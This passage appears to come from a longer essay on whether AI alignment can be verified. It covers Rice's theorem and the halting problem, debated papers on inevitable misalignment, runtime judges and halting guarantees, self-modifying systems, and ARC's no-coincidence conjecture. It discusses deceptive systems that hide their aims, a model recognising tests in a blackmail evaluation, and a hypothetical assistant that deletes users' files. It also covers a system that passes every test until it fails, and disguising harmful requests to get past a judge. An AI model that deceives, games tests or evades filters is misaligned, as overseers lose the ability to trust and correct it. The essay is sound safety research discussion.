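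The differences matter most for the universal prior. A network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, whatever its weights are, so it can't simulate a universe for long enough that civilisations evolve. Writing out its reasoning lets it compute for longer, but not nearly long enough. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also changes one set of weights in small steps rather than drawing programs at random according to their length. A complicated agent would have to develop from parts that were already useful or at least didn't worsen performance, whereas the universal prior gives full weight to a program that is useless until it is complete.

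Real training does meet some of the other premises. It rewards a system for its outputs, so two systems that behave identically in training get the same reward whatever their aims. Language models can also learn new tasks from examples in their prompts, which is the sort of internal learning that Hubinger's argument depends on. But the argument also depends on that learning selecting a deceptive program, which nobody has shown. Models can sometimes tell when people are testing them, as Claude did in most runs of the blackmail test. A deceptive system would need this ability, but having it doesn't show that Claude has a hidden aim.

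The case for safe imitation only partly fits present systems. Language models begin by imitating text, but developers then reward them for completing tasks, and companies have greatly expanded this stage. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible, which they consider a serious danger to humanity. When developers reward success rather than resemblance to people, training no longer penalizes a plan for being one that no person would have thought of.

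## What can be proved about an arbitrary program

In its broadest sense, "arbitrary computation" means any program at all, including programs no search would pick. Mathematicians have proved that no general test can identify which of these programs will misbehave. This doesn't imply that misalignment is inevitable, although some researchers conclude that it does.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

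Some programs finish and others run for ever. Working out which a given program will do is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve it for every program. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because one that is still going after a year might still stop later. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether this program stops.

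No program can read any program's code and always determine correctly whether that program stops. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program that gives its own code to the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker outputs "stops", the program loops forever, and if the checker outputs "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

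A perfect test for misbehaviour is also impossible. Let T be any program, and suppose an assistant answers every request helpfully while running T in the background, one step per request. If T ever stops, the assistant starts deleting its users' files. As long as people keep using it, the assistant will eventually misbehave if and only if T stops. A perfect test for misbehaviour could therefore determine whether any program stops, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. If T searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one, proving the assistant safe would also prove the conjecture.

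Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose that programs that never output anything lack the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program T, we can build a new program that runs T to the end and then does whatever q does. If T stops, the new program behaves like q and so has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. A test for the property would therefore also be a test for whether T stops. If programs without output have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as its length, which anyone can check by reading it.

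### Is misalignment inevitable?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that sufficiently general AI can never be perfectly aligned. They reason that a system that can run any program will behave in ways no procedure can fully predict, and that anything powerful enough to control it would have the same problem. Their proof, in the paper's supplementary information, describes an agent that simulates another program. The agent's outputs settle down if that program stops and keep changing if it doesn't, so no general procedure can tell whether such agents settle down. They then extend this result to "any LLM AI agent" and conclude that steering an AI's behaviour is also impossible.

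The argument is sound for the constructed agents but not when extended to other agents. Any test that has to work for every program will fail on some, including the constructed agents. We can't conclude anything from this about an agent that has no such simulation. The constructed agents aren't necessarily misaligned either. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the assistant that looks for exceptions to it will always answer helpfully, even if nobody can prove that it will.

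Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So some safe programs can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms.

Undecidability counts against the claim that every capable system is misaligned. If that claim were true, a test that always returned "misaligned" would be correct for every capable system. So if no perfect test exists for capable systems, at least one of them must be aligned.

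Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues seem to use "misalignment" broadly, to mean any behaviour that people can't fully predict or control. Their claim is more plausible in that sense, but also much less alarming. They think AI is unlikely to develop its own intent to harm people, and they see human misuse as the main risk.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had answered a similar argument five years earlier in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Alfonseca and colleagues had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent system. The CSER researchers replied that engineers verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and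 stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this by assuming that a superintelligent system might run any program as part of its work, so that ensuring its safety would mean ensuring the safety of every program. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it could still outperform people at every task they normally face. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

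This reply shows that the theorem doesn't rule out verification, but verification may still not work for today's systems. The engineers who verified an operating system could write its code with the proof in mind, whereas nobody writes a neural network's weights. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Setting agents against one another

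Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose to manage misalignment by having many AI agents with different goals keep one another in check. They call this "agentic neurodivergence" and compare it to diversity in an ecosystem. If the agents' objectives are unrelated, the probability that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. For example, if ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion.

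If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the proposal depends on whether the other agents could stop a harmful one. The agents' failures may not be independent, though, because language models learn from overlapping data and represent many things in similar ways. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the commercial models in their experiment resembled one another.

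In that experiment, language models held ten debates on ethical questions, once with commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and once with open models, which anyone can download and modify. One question was how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The researchers gave the models roles, such as putting people first or balancing the environment against the economy. The models took turns, and "red agents" tried to upset any agreement with provocative arguments. The red agent was a human expert on AI ethics in the commercial debates, and Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama were the red agents in the open ones. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The debates produced 1,029 comments in all.

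To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a stability score:

0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

The meaning term measures how closely the comment matches the previous seven comments in the debate. The other two terms measure how little the comment's complexity and emotional tone have changed. The researchers counted any drop below a threshold as a change of opinion. They calculated a threshold for each topic, between 0.3 and 0.7.

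By this measure, the open models changed their opinions often, mostly after the red agents' interventions, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters of distinct ideas. The commercial models rarely changed their opinions, stayed positive and covered a narrower range of ideas. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are more diverse and form a more resilient ecosystem. King's College London, in a press release about the study, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), also says that the commercial models' rigidity makes them harder to correct if they are already off course.

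The score is a doubtful measure of opinion. A model that repeats its view while the others change the subject can lose points for meaning. If its new comment is also longer and gloomier, it might score 0.8 for meaning, 0.5 for complexity and 0.3 for tone. Its combined score would be 0.56, which would count as a change of opinion if the threshold were 0.6. The method for crediting a change to a red agent is also doubtful. One of its two measures relies on finding a red agent's comment close to the change in time and meaning, but the stated time window includes comments made just after the change, which can't have caused it.

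The two groups also faced different opponents, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from the models being open. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that having two red agents probably made the open models' responses more variable. They checked the automatic scores on a sample of debates without using independent raters.

Even if the open models did change their minds more often, that isn't clearly good. The red agents got other models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments, and a model that others can talk out of a harmful view may be just as easy to talk into one. Since the debates measured only what the models wrote, they can't show whether a group of agents would stop one of its members from doing harm.

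### Building systems that can be checked

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from the same theorem but argue that, since no test works for every program, developers should build AI systems from parts they have already proved safe, rather than train a system first and test it afterwards.

They assume that someone has written a judge, J, a program that looks at an input i and an output o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A model M is aligned if

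J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i

Developers would start with a few components that meet this condition and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all aligned by construction. Halting can be guaranteed in the same way. One layer of a neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers also halts.

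This also means Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single fixed network with limited input size and running time. Anyone could in principle try every input and have the judge check every output. That is easy for the network that adds modulo 113. But at eight bits per character, a text of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible inputs. A computer trying a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Melo and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a linear formula and checking each region as a whole, but a large network can have an enormous number of regions.

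Their main suggestion is to run the judge alongside the model and check each output before it is sent, rather than checking inputs in advance. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. The combined system always satisfies the judge, whatever concepts or aims the model has, so nobody needs to understand the model's internal computation.

Writing the judge is the difficult part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge for the AI system that guards the diamond would have to recognise a hidden theft, but a judge that relied on the video would approve the theft. Melo and colleagues also point out that someone can disguise a harmful request as one the model accepts, and then translate the approved answer back into the harmful one.

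Another problem is that an AI system may never stop. A language model writes one token at a time and could in principle go on forever, so developers limit the length of its answer. An agent runs the model in a further loop of acting, looking at the result and acting again, and this loop may have no limit. If the agent never finishes, the judge may never get a final output to check. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to be guaranteed to stop, for example by having a counter shut it down after a fixed number of steps.

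They also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by making its utility

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time t. If no reward exceeds 100 and the penalty grows by 1 each step, the utility is negative after step 100 whatever the system achieves. But this works only if the system pursues U, and part of the question is whether a trained system pursues the aim its developers chose. A counter outside the system's control works whatever the system pursues.

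A system that always halts can still do harm before it halts, for example by deleting files. Melo and colleagues agree that a guarantee of halting doesn't make a system aligned. With that guarantee, a finite check could determine whether the system is aligned, though the check may take far too long to carry out.

### Finite systems and systems that rewrite themselves

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that halting helps less than Melo and colleagues hope. He accepts that a finite check can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for PSPACE-hard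 problems. He compares this to chess, where a finite calculation would find the best move in every position, but there are about 10⁴⁴ positions.

A safety guarantee is even harder to prove if it has to hold for every finite system at once. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide which logical statements are true of all finite structures. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program T, one can write a statement that describes a run of T from its first step to the step where it stops. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if T stops. A procedure that could decide whether all finite structures violate the description could therefore decide whether T ever stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

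This objection, which Gumbau Mezquita raises against Melo and colleagues, applies only to part of their proposal. A proof that a construction method preserves safety can cover infinitely many systems, just as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers infinitely many sums. Melo and colleagues therefore don't need a procedure that decides every question about every finite system.

His second result concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Let Φ be the rule by which a program x turns into its next version, Φ(x), and let P be the property of being safe. We would like to know in advance for which programs the change makes no difference to safety:

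x has P if and only if Φ(x) has P

Suppose that Φ, which turns a program into its next version, makes some safe programs unsafe but leaves the safety status of others unchanged. Suppose also that what the next version computes depends only on what the present version computes. Then whether a program keeps its safety status under Φ is also a property of what it computes, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide this for every program.

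Testing doesn't solve this problem. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that changes after every test, so it has always passed every test so far but would fail the next one, much like the series of remainder programs. He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor that is too simple will miss some violations, and one as general as the system it supervises will need a supervisor of its own.

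Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be permanently certified as safe. This is too strong because it assumes Φ can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a filter that checks its outputs, and can't bypass that filter. It can keep learning new skills, and every version will still satisfy the filter's judge. He acknowledges that restricting Φ avoids the theorem, though the system then gives up some capacity for self-improvement. He also says his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

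### Does surprising behaviour always have a reason?

Trying every input is infeasible for a large network, but it may be unnecessary if the network's behaviour has a reason that someone could check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, we would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

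The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. Such a circuit, C, has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

If the outputs were random, this would be an astonishing coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

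(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program, V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice s, and meets two conditions:

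- For every circuit C that has the property, there is some short s for which V(C, s) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such s.

"Fast" and "short" mean that V's running time and the advice's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice is meant to describe the structure that explains the coincidence, such as "every bit is flipped". It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may sometimes accept a circuit that doesn't have the property. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit gives a certain result, there is a short proof of that fact.

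A trained neural network is surprising in a similar way, because it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights. The Alignment Research Center wants to explain such behaviour completely from the network's internal structure, and the conjecture is a precise version of its belief that such explanations exist. These explanations could help developers estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in tests and detect when a system gives a good-looking output for an unusual reason, as in a hidden theft from the vault.

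Even if the conjecture is true, people might not understand the explanations. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require that they can, because it considers it unsafe to assume that people can understand the structures that matter for safety. The explanation for a network's good behaviour might therefore use no human concepts, as long as a program could check it. The conjecture also guarantees only that a short explanation exists, not that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. And it covers only behaviour too regular to be chance, so a failure on one strange input might have no special explanation.

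Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Its authors think that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. According to the preface to *A computational no coincidence principle*, the essay's Alignment Forum version, the center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hadn't worked on it directly for a while, although its research agenda partly depends on it.

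There is modest evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had an obvious structure that explained it. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* offers a proof that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. This makes the conjecture more useful if it is true, but also easier to refute, since a counterexample to any of the stronger versions would then count against it. *refuting NCP*, a set of sceptical notes, predicts that the principle holds for many systems that can be compressed into a shorter description, but not in general.

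The center has since moved on to a related conjecture. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about its research, calls this the matching sampling principle. Suppose we can estimate some quantity, such as how often a network gives a certain answer, by running the network on random inputs. According to the principle, we should be able to estimate it at least as well by analysing the network's structure. The center is studying this in simple, untrained networks with random weights.
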